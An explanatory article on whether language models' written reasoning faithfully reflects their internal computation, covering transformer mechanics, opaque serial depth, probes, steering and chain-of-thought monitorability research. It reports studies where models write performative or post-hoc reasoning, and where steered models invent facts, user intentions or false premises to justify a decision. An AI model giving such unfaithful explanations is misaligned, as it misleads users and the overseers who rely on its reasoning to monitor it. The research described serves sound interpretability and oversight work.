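# Can the text a language model writes explain what it computes inside?

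## What happens between a model's internal states and the text it writes?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. When a user types a question, the model writes the answer one token at a time, choosing each token based on all the text before it. Tokens are words, parts of words and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The network computes each choice with long lists of numbers rather than words, multiplying and adding them. Researchers call these lists activations or internal states.

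Models also write about their own work, both when they reason in text before answering and when they explain an answer afterwards on request. Researchers disagree about whether this writing tells a reader why the model behaved as it did. Much of the disagreement depends on how much of the internal computation appears in the text and what happens to the rest.

### From one token to the next

Almost every language model in use is a transformer, a network that is mostly a stack of near-identical layers. As an example, we can follow the last token of the prompt "The capital of France is", which is "is", through these layers.

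The network looks up the token "is" in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, for each item in the vocabulary. In the textbook version, it then adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the sequence (many newer models instead encode position inside the layers, by rotating vectors). The result, which might have 4,096 numbers, is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

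Each layer adds twice. Attention comes first, and it moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes three others, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with matrices that stay fixed after training. It compares the query at "is" with the key at every position up to and including "is" itself, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted average of the values to the stream. That is how the vector at "is" can come to contain something about "France". A feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time, then transforms the vector and adds its own result. With h for the stream at one position:

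h ← h + attention(h, vectors at earlier positions)

h ← h + feedforward(h)

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the entire pass in seven lines of pseudocode, with those two updates at its core.

After its last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and a sampling step draws one token, here most likely "Paris". *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that everything before the draw is deterministic. The draw is random unless the software uses greedy decoding, which always takes the top-scoring token. The software then appends the chosen token to the sequence and runs the computation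 again on the longer text.

The token goes back into the model as its number in the vocabulary. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) distinguishes this token history from the characters on the screen, which are only a rendering of it for people. Later passes do not use the rendering.

### How much a token leaves behind

Different internal states can produce the same word, as a toy model shows. Its vocabulary is "yes", "no" and "perhaps", and its final vector has two numbers. The score for "yes" is the first number, the score for "no" is the second, and the score for "perhaps" is minus their sum. A final vector of (3, 1) gives scores of 3, 1 and −4, which softmax turns into probabilities of 88%, 12% and about 0.1%. A final vector of (2, 1.9) gives 52%, 47% and about 0.1%. Greedy decoding picks the most likely word, so it outputs "yes" in both cases, and the reader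 can't see that "yes" was much more likely than "no" in the first case but only slightly more likely in the second. The same state can also produce different words. With random sampling, the vector (3, 1) produces "no" about one time in eight.

A simple calculation puts an upper bound on the information lost when a model turns an internal state into a token. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) carries at most 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, about 3,855 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) gives the same calculation for a model with shorter vectors, with about 15 bits for a token and 40,960 for a vector.

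Both figures are maxima, and a running model reaches neither. A token carries its full 17 bits only when all 131,072 candidates are equally likely. The toy vector (3, 1), with its 88% "yes", conveys about half a bit per word on average, compared with a maximum of 1.58 for three words. Many of the vector's 65,536 bits may add nothing, because its numbers can vary together and later layers may not respond to a change in the last decimal place. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), a paper on compressing what software tools send to a model, therefore gives a vector's capacity as d_eff × log₂ B, where d_eff is the number of effective coordinates and B is the number of distinguishable values on each. If 500 of the 4,096 coordinates were effective and each had four distinguishable values, the vector would hold 1,000 bits.

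In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured something closer to the usable amount. They froze a model, put one adjustable vector in front of its input, and tuned the vector until the model could reproduce a chosen passage from it. Their best model, Llama-3.1-8B, recovered passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% of tokens correct. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the passage by roughly 4,900 bits. That is about 7% of the nominal 65,536 bits in one of Llama-3.1-8B's vectors, which have 4,096 numbers each. When random words replaced prose, the longest recoverable passage fell to 792 tokens but the information fell only to about 4,500 bits, so the limit seems to be on information rather than length.

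Even 4,900 bits is nearly 300 times what one token can carry, so the gap is still large after the correction, though less than a tenth of the size first reported. But Kuratov and colleagues found their vectors by a search tailored to each passage, and the result doesn't imply that a model packs its own activations so tightly. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a rougher indication of what happens when a model runs normally. It estimates the entropy of activations, a measure of how much they vary. The entropy at a given layer rises as the preceding text gets longer and then levels off, later in deeper layers than in shallow ones.

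Each token can carry up to 17 bits, and a model can pass on more information by writing more tokens. A thousand tokens of written reasoning can carry up to 17,000 bits.

### The text fixes the state without making it readable

Information the vector held beyond the chosen token can remain available after the model outputs that token. Attention at later positions uses the keys and values from earlier ones, which the software running the model stores in the key-value cache. A partial result computed at "is" can therefore affect the computation ten tokens later, even if it never appeared in the text.

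In an ordinary transformer, the cache holds nothing that can't be recomputed from the text and the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. The activations at any position depend only on the weights and the tokens up to that position, because attention doesn't cover later tokens. Deleting the cache and running the same tokens through the model again therefore reproduces the same activations. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, checked this on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Keys and values recomputed from the residual stream matched the cached ones bit for bit, and under greedy decoding the models produced the same 30 tokens with or without the cache. In layers where attention covers only a sliding window of recent text (29 of 34 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model), recomputing a key also requires the token's place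 within the window, but this adds no hidden content.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word, so anything that carries over must be on the board. A transformer has slightly more to work with, because it also reproduces all its earlier intermediate work, identically, each time it adds a word, but that work is also determined by the text so far.

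A model's internal states can also identify the text it was given. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer with randomly initialised weights, two different texts almost surely produce different final vectors at the last position, and that this remains true after ordinary training. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two texts with the same vector. The paper also describes a procedure that recovered exact texts from activations. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the hidden text is "a b". The procedure tries each letter in first place, keeps the one whose activation matches, then tries each letter after "a". It needs the activations at every position of a layer, and recovering a text efficiently from the last vector alone remains an unsolved problem.

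The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, and its proof does not cover weights or activations that someone has deliberately rounded to a coarse grid. Exactness matters because a vector of 65,536 bits has fewer possible values than there are texts of 3,856 tokens from a 131,072-token vocabulary, so at least two texts of that length must share a vector, though nobody is likely to encounter such a pair. The theorem also counts two vectors as distinct even if they differ only slightly, while later layers may respond to both in the same way. The mapping can therefore be lossless even though the entropy measurements level off.

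Given the weights, then, the text is a full record of the state. It is a record in the sense in which the seed of a random-number generator is a record of every number the generator will produce: it settles them all, and tells nothing to someone who doesn't run the generator. Feed one sentence to two models and the text is the same while the activations differ. A person who does have the weights can compute every activation, and ends up with 4,096 unlabelled numbers for each position at each layer. (In practice there are small departures. Text beyond the model's maximum context drops out, and differences in how chips round can change the last digits.)

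### How far a model can get in one pass

Later positions can use results that the model has computed but not written down, but only in higher layers. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes these results as frozen at their depth. A result that appears at layer 20 is available at later positions only from layer 21 upwards. It can't return to layer 1, whereas the sampled token enters there as new input. A chain of dependent steps that runs purely through activations can therefore have at most as many steps as the model has layers, however long the text is.

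Suppose a model must work out where five cups end up after a long list of swaps. Each swap acts on the result of the one before, but a network doesn't need a separate layer for each one. It can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a thousand swaps. But the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the model has layers. If the model writes down the arrangement after each swap, each pass has to handle only one swap.

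Li and colleagues made this precise using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only a small class of highly parallel problems if it answers immediately. If it first writes T intermediate tokens, and the length of its vectors grows slowly with the input, it can solve any problem that a logic circuit of T gates can. They then trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition, which parallelises well, needed few layers. The other three were composing permutations (as in the cups example), repeated squaring and evaluating logic circuits, all of which theorists believe to be inherently serial. Without intermediate steps, these tasks either needed a very deep network or could not be solved even with one. Shallow networks could solve them when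 they wrote out the steps.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) asked how many steps a transformer must write to solve different kinds of problems, given the length of the input.

| Written steps | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class of highly parallel computations, which probably excludes the cup task |
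| About log n | At most what a computer with logarithmic memory can solve; probably still not whether one point in a directed network can reach another |
| About n | Enough to simulate any finite-state machine, cups included |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The word "probably" is there because the claim depends on conjectures that most theorists accept but nobody has proved. The positive results also assume a slightly idealised transformer, and Kolaitis and Sengupta stress that small choices about attention or precision can change the results considerably. A more basic limitation is that the theorems concern inputs that grow without bound and weights that could exist, so they don't show whether a particular model with 60 layers can do a particular twelve-step problem in one pass, or whether training would find the weights for it.

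*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the longest chain of elementary operations between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary transformer, that chain lies within one pass. The paper's upper bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest Gemma 3 model examined to 11,662 for the largest. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens: L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), with the logarithms rounded up. For 32 layers, 4,096 numbers and 131,072 tokens, that is 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. The number of layers matters most, because making a model wider or its text longer increases the depth only logarithmically. Among openly released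 models that reason in text, the paper found no depth above 17,000 and only slow growth over recent years.

Some designs loosen the limit. Wang and colleagues feed the last top-layer vector back in along with the sampled token, so that computation can continue through the whole text without being written down. In latent reasoning, the intermediate steps are vectors with no tokens in between. It is unclear whether the most capable commercial models still use the ordinary design. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model passes its vectors through some layers repeatedly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it, and replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, the company's 2023 model.

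An ordinary transformer therefore has to put some of its working into text when a chain of dependent steps is long enough. The theorems don't specify what form that working takes. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term follows from all the earlier ones: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that computes 42 by writing out the terms needs every one of them, but the list doesn't explain how it got 42 because it doesn't include the rule. Two other programs could also reach 42 while writing different text. One could work out two terms at a time and write down only every other one. The other could add ten to everything it writes and subtract ten whenever it reads, so its text would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52.

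Whether language models do anything like the third program is an empirical question, but there is reason to expect them to use words with their ordinary meanings by default. Models first learn to predict text that people wrote, and they predict it better by using words as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue partly on this basis that tokens can be treated as readable. They add that the argument weakens as later training rewards correct answers with less regard for natural prose.

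### Kinds of text, and what makes an explanation good

A model writes all its text through the same loop, but each kind of text relates differently to the computation. The answer is usually what needs explaining. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer, can be part of what causes the answer, because the passes that produce the answer take it as input. A self-explanation, the account a model gives when someone asks how it reached its answer, normally comes too late to be a cause. It might still be accurate, since attention gives the model access to its earlier activations, but the set-up doesn't guarantee that the model uses them in its explanation.

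Code is unusual because another program runs it. When an interpreter executes a script the model wrote, the script determines what happens next, but we still don't know why the model wrote that script and not another. Lastly, descriptions of activations come from outside the computation they describe. For instance, an activation verbalizer is a second language model trained to put the first one's vectors into words.

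Three terms are useful for judging all of these as explanations. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what actually produced the behaviour. Levy and colleagues take this notion from a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. It is *complete* if it leaves out nothing that mattered to the behaviour. Completeness is a much stronger requirement than being a full record of the state in the sense above, since any text is such a record and being one explains nothing by itself.

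A hypothetical example shows the difference between plausible, faithful and complete explanations. A model compares two job applications and recommends the first, Ms Adler's, explaining that she has more experience. She does, so the explanation is plausible. But when someone swaps the order of the files, the model recommends the other applicant, and when someone deletes Ms Adler's extra years of experience but leaves the order alone, it still recommends her. The explanation is therefore unfaithful, because it misstates why the model chose her. If the model had written that it chose her because her file came first, the explanation would be faithful, though incomplete if a spelling mistake in the other applicant's letter had also influenced the choice. Most readers would probably still prefer the explanation about experience, so their approval is not a reliable test of faithfulness.

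### Three ways to check

Since plausibility is no guide, a test of faithfulness has to get at the computation by some route other than the explanation itself.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a particular piece of information in a model's activations. For example, a researcher might collect activations from several thousand worked problems, label each problem by whether the model's eventual answer was right, and train the classifier to predict the label. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) notes that simple probes can predict, to some extent, tokens that a model has yet to write. According to *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), a review, activations in reasoning models indicate whether an answer will be correct before the model has finished writing the relevant reasoning. A successful probe shows that the information is present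 but not that the model uses it, since a classifier can detect information that has no effect on what the model does next.

An intervention goes further by deliberately changing something and observing the behaviour. Swapping the order of the job applications was one example. Researchers can also change the chain of thought, by deleting a step or inserting an error, or change an activation, by overwriting it with one from another run or by adding a chosen vector to it, which is called steering. Boman measures the effect as the error rate without the change minus the error rate with it, averaged over many items and, where sampling is random, over repeated draws. A difference shows that the behaviour is sensitive to that change but doesn't identify a single root cause, because whatever happens at one stage alters every stage after it. If the model has more than one way of reaching the same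 answer, finding no difference is only weak evidence that the changed part played no role.

Vocabulary projection, which many papers call the logit lens, shows which tokens an activation would favour if the model converted it directly into output. The researcher takes the vector from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers and multiplies it by the output matrix. In the three-word model, a vector of (1, 2) halfway up would give "no", even if later layers changed it to (3, 1) and the model wrote "yes". The method needs no labels and, in its basic form, no training, but it can describe an activation only in single tokens, and middle layers may store information in a form that the output matrix does not fit. Later variants learn a correction for each layer, and *Future Lens* (2023) extends the approach to tokens several places ahead to test how much of the coming text one activation already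 contains.

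## Does the written reasoning produce the answer, or is the answer settled first?

A chain of thought can help cause the answer that follows it, but its position before the answer doesn't show that it did. Someone who has to show their working for 6 × 7 will probably remember 42 first, then write working that is correct but isn't how they got the answer. Researchers call such reasoning post hoc. A model can reason this way whenever it can solve the problem in a single pass.

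### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

One way to test for post-hoc reasoning is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues developed several versions of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), and later work still uses them. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice benchmarks, using a chat model with 175 billion parameters. The chains were short by current standards, averaging four sentences.

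In the truncation test, the researchers cut each chain of reasoning before the first sentence and after every sentence, and made the model answer immediately. For each fraction of the chain kept, they plotted how often the answer matched the one from the full chain. The area above this curve measures how much the answer depended on the text. If the area is zero, the model gives its final answer however early the researchers cut the chain.

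For the error test, the researchers changed one sentence in the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. In one question, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model has to work out what percentage of the whole population own at least four. It originally multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%, so in this case the answer clearly depended on the text.

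| Benchmark | Area, truncation | Area, inserted error | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

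The written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three school-science benchmarks. How much the model relied on the reasoning had little to do with whether it improved accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest reliance, although reasoning improved accuracy there by only one point. On HellaSwag, the reasoning influenced the model's answers but made them less accurate.

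The paraphrase test checks whether the wording of a chain of thought carries information that a human reader would miss. A second model, which had not seen the question, reworded the start of each chain, and the first model continued from the new version. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the model used the meaning of the sentences rather than a code hidden in their wording. With rows of dots in place of the chain, the model was no more accurate than when it answered immediately.

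Model size mattered too. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model more often changed its answer after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues then asked models of different sizes to add 2 to 16 numbers. Larger models relied less on the text, and models of every size relied less on it for easier sums. How much a model relies on the text seems to depend on how hard the problem is for that model.

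Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are limited because they had no independent way to see the model's internal reasoning. If a model gives the same answer when cut off halfway through its written reasoning, it may have already settled on that answer, or it may have done the remaining reasoning silently when it had to answer early. Either way, the model didn't need to write the second half, but in the second case it might still have used that half to work out the answer when it was free to write it.

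### Following the answer through the activations

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added evidence from inside two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which both reason at length before answering. The four-option questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems.

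The researchers tried to predict the model's eventual answer at each point in the chain in three ways. The first was an attention probe, which learns how to weight the activations at all positions so far and combines them to predict A, B, C or D. They used it because simple probes on a single token's activation did no better than chance. The second was forced answering, which is Lanham and colleagues' truncation test. In the third, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the chain up to that point and named the option the text had reached, or replied that there wasn't one yet.

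On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved gradually. The paper measures this difference by comparing how steeply the accuracy curves rise. If the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over the chain while the reader's rises from 30% to 90%, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.60 and the gap is 0.50. In that case, most of what the reader learned from the text was already available in the activations. If both had risen from 30% to 90%, the gap would be zero. The published figures average this gap over intervals of 5% of the chain, using smoothed curves.

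| Model and benchmark | Gap, probe and reader | Gap, forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps writing as if it were undecided after its activations already strongly favour one answer. When DeepSeek-R1 had to define the term "New World Order", a probe reading its activations had over 90% confidence in one answer before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change.

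The contrast between benchmarks is large for DeepSeek-R1 but smaller for GPT-OSS, whose gap on the hard questions is still about half its gap on the easy ones. The gap compares slopes, so it would be zero even if the reader stayed 40 points behind the probe throughout. Some of the delay may also come from the way people write arguments, with the conclusion at the end. Even if a chain honestly ruled out three options before naming the fourth, the reader could not identify the answer until late in the text.

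If reasoning is performative, it might include fake changes of mind, such as "wait, let me reconsider" from a model whose answer is fixed. The researchers looked separately at the DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU-Redux in which the probe began at 90% confidence or more and never fell below it (215 of 522). Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% in the others. According to the paper's abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading, but these figures show only that they are about twice as common when the model is less certain. Their timing was inconsistent. Reconsiderations tended to follow a jump in the probe's prediction for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux but to come before one for GPT-OSS, and the pattern changed when the researchers varied the definition of a jump or the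 number of steps they searched.

They also tested four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. The probes for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models all improved late, in much the same way. Only the full R1's probe was highly accurate almost from the start. The gap between probe and reader early in the chain was also narrower for the smaller models, which fits the earlier finding that models rely less on text when a question is easy for them.

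The probe could also save computation. Stopping DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once the probe was 95% confident, and using the probe's prediction as the answer, kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU-Redux with 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy, with half the tokens. So even where the text and the activations advanced together, much of the text could be cut with little loss of accuracy.

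### Decisions before the first reasoning token

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model has already decided, before it writes any reasoning, to call a tool, such as a weather service or a search function, or to reply without one. The researchers trained simple probes on activations from just before the first reasoning token in two smaller reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B.

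Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random case where the model went on to call a tool above a random case where it didn't. Guessing would score 50%. The probes scored above 90% for both models on both benchmarks, and above 95% in three of the four combinations. Accuracy then dropped when the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning, and recovered to nearly 100% by the end. The predictions before and after the reasoning agreed in more than 80% of cases.

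The researchers used steering to test whether this signal affects the decision. They averaged the activations that preceded tool calls, subtracted the average of those that didn't, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations on new questions. According to the abstract, this flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The range was 11% to 79% with reasoning switched on and steering at its strongest. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task didn't flip any decisions.

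When steering changed Qwen's decision, the written reasoning often justified the new one. One user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool adjusted the volume. Without steering, Qwen wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote that the tool was for volume, then that the right response was to set the volume to 100, and did so. Two other language models classified how the responses had changed. On one benchmark, they agreed on 58 cases where steering had made Qwen call a tool, and in 53 of those Qwen had invented facts, default settings or user intentions to support the call. When steering made Qwen decide against calling a tool, most of the responses on that benchmark showed long hesitation, with few invented reasons.

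These results show that reasoning can adapt to a decision imposed by steering the model's activations. They are weaker evidence that the model normally decides before it reasons. A probe may predict a tool call because the question makes one likely, just as a person could guess from "What's the weather in Oslo?" that a weather service will be useful. The steering also affected the reasoning itself, because Esakkiraja and colleagues took their vector from the moment before reasoning but applied it while the model processed the prompt and throughout its writing. When they steered Qwen towards tools on one benchmark, 62% of decisions flipped with reasoning switched on and 29% with it off. If the reasoning merely justified a decision already made, switching it off should have made less difference.

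*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar pattern for answers to questions. Probes could predict the answer before the reasoning started, and steering the model along the probe's direction changed the answer. When steering pushed a model to a wrong answer, the model sometimes wrote false premises to support it, sometimes drew a conclusion that didn't follow from its premises, and often did both.

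### Which steps matter

So far the question has been whether a chain matters as a whole. It's also possible for some steps to matter and others not. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time, for instance by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", deleted everything after it, and asked for the answer. They measured the margin between the score of the correct answer and that of its strongest rival, and expressed the loss as a percentage:

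loss = 100 × (margin with clean chain − margin with corrupted chain) / |margin with clean chain|

A loss of 100% means the corruption removed the whole margin, and a negative loss means the model favoured the correct answer more strongly afterwards. On grade-school arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B both lost about 96%, and Gemma-2-9B lost 61%. On artificial logic puzzles, the losses were 21% for Llama, 84% for DeepSeek-Coder and −52% for Gemma, which still got 99% of the puzzles right. The paper interprets Gemma's result as a case where the model already has the answer and the chain only interferes.

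Ye and colleagues also argue that influence fades along the chain. They place a "reasoning horizon", the step whose corruption does most damage, 70% to 85% of the way through, and report that later steps have little or negative effect. Their step counts don't all fit that range. The horizon is step 5 of 8 for one model on arithmetic, and the last step for two of the three models on the logic puzzles, which leaves no later steps where influence could fade. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the design also can't separate two explanations. Corrupting step 7 may do little damage because the model ignores step 7, or because steps 1 to 6 were enough. With three models of under 10 billion parameters and 100 examples per task, the paper shows that influence is uneven but doesn't establish a general rule about where it ends.

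In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of individual reasoning steps without corrupting any of them. They cut a chain of reasoning just before a step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same with the step included. The difference between the two rates is the step's *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning. In one geometry solution, two self-checks looked almost identical, but the first had no effect. In the second, the model found a sign error, and the chance of reaching the final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

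Steps like the second one were rare. With Qwen3-1.7B's extended thinking mode off, only about 2% of its steps changed the chance of the final answer by more than ten percentage points, and the share was even lower with the mode on. Hard competition problems almost always had at least one such step and easy ones had fewer, the same pattern as in the truncation and probe experiments.

Du and colleagues also found that thinking mode increased the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards, from 24% to 61%. They conclude that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins, which goes further than the measurement supports. A model may be likely to succeed only because it will go on to write out its reasoning, just as someone who reliably adds long columns of figures on paper might fail without it. Du and colleagues make the same point about single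 steps. When a strong model works through a logical formula, a step can be necessary and still have no advantage, because the model would have written an equivalent step anyway. The truncation test cuts the reasoning short, whereas this one lets the model finish it, so the two tests can give different results for the same chain without either being wrong.

### Predictions and interventions can both mislead

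A probe may be able to predict an answer before the model has decided on it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared what probes could read from a model's activations with the answer the model gave when asked directly at the same point in its chain of thought. Probes could read intermediate results, such as carried digits, along the chain, but the direct answer changed considerably and usually settled on the correct one only near the end.

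This objection is weaker against *Reasoning Theater* than against the tool-use study. In *Reasoning Theater*, the forced answers were also accurate early on MMLU-Redux, so DeepSeek-R1 could already produce the answer that its activations predicted. The tool-use study based its claim about timing on probes alone, and their accuracy dipped in the middle. Newer probes try to draw finer distinctions. The probe in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) sorts each sentence by whether the model has no answer yet, a provisional answer or its final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates signals about the final answer from signals about what the model is about to write.

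Interventions have a different problem, which is that changing the reasoning can change how the model uses it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found this in *Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University study submitted to COLM 2026. They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers through a fixed sequence of steps, such as 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. They then altered a number in one step, for example writing 611 + 30 instead of 511 + 30, and checked whether the model continued with 641 or still wrote 541.

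On average, the model followed the altered number only 39.3% of the time. That doesn't necessarily mean that most of the written steps fail to drive the next one. When the researchers let the model continue freely and labelled 60 of the results by hand, it had openly corrected the error in 73% of them, with phrases such as "Wait". In another 23%, it reached the right sum through an odd detour or simply wrote it down. It carried the error through to a wrong final answer in 3%.

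Error tests insert a mistake into a model's written reasoning and treat an unchanged answer as a sign that the model didn't use that reasoning. But the answer can also stay the same because the model used the text and corrected the mistake. Error tests can therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its reasoning.

The last experiment tested this directly on one addition step. The researchers recorded the attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, while the model solved other, error-free sums. They then altered a number as before but forced the model to use the recorded weights. The model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when it could set its own weights. With weights recorded from runs that contained an error, it did so 14.7% of the time, so using recorded weights didn't by itself cause the increase. The model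 seems to rely on the previous step when nothing is wrong, but its attention shifts away from a number that has been altered.

Kang and colleagues tested one easy task, and the effect was weaker in most of the other steps they examined. Fixing the attention weights is also an intervention, and it puts the model in a state it wouldn't reach by itself. They cite earlier work on the opposite error, in which an intervention activates a normally idle pathway and makes something look like a cause when it usually isn't. Steering could produce this error, particularly with a vector strong enough to make a model treat a volume control as a music player.

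### Rewarding reasoning that is informative about the answer

Training may be able to strengthen a weak connection between a model's reasoning and its output. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that helps predict their output. They tried to increase the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), which measures how much the chain of thought Z reduces uncertainty about the output O for someone who already knows the prompt X.

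During training, the model writes n chains for the same prompt, each followed by an output. The reward for chain zᵢ with output oᵢ is:

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

The first term is the log probability of the output given its own chain. The second uses the average probability of the same output over all n chains. |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose there are four chains and the output is the single token "B". If "B" has a probability of 0.9 after two of the chains, including its own, and 0.1 after the other two, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If "B" has a probability of 0.9 after all four, the reward is zero, because "B" is equally likely whichever chain the model writes.

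The researchers added a cap on the reward for chains that were already informative, so that training concentrated on the others. They also added a penalty for changes in the outputs that follow from a given chain, which discourages the model from giving ordinary sentences a private meaning. The training used no labels for good or bad behaviour and no feedback from a reader of the text.

In one experiment, researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to shorten its reasoning, which made it leave out steps that a reader would need. They then applied the new training and had another language model score how complete and understandable the reasoning was. On GPQA-Diamond, the new training recovered 56% of the loss in the average score while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

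The researchers separately tested whether the text did more to produce the answer, using Du and colleagues' method. The share of chains with at least one passage that clearly changed the likely answer rose slightly in every comparison. For the original GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA-Diamond, it rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, with widely overlapping margins of error, while the average chain grew from 71 sentences to 115. For GPT-OSS-20B on questions of everyday ethics, it rose from 15% to 18%, but the chains nearly doubled in length, so influential passages became less frequent within them. The clearest improvement was in the model with shortened reasoning, where more chains contained influential passages and those passages were also more frequent within the chains.

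The small gains make sense because the objective doesn't directly target whether the reasoning causes the answer. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper that introduced the reward, notes that mutual information can be positive even when the chain is a post-hoc explanation or just contains part of the output. A model could settle on "B", write "so it must be B", and score well if its other chains led to different answers. The reward also provides no training signal when a model gives the same answer to a question every time, because there is no uncertainty for the chain to reduce. Models probably do this on many of the easy questions where reasoning looks most performative.

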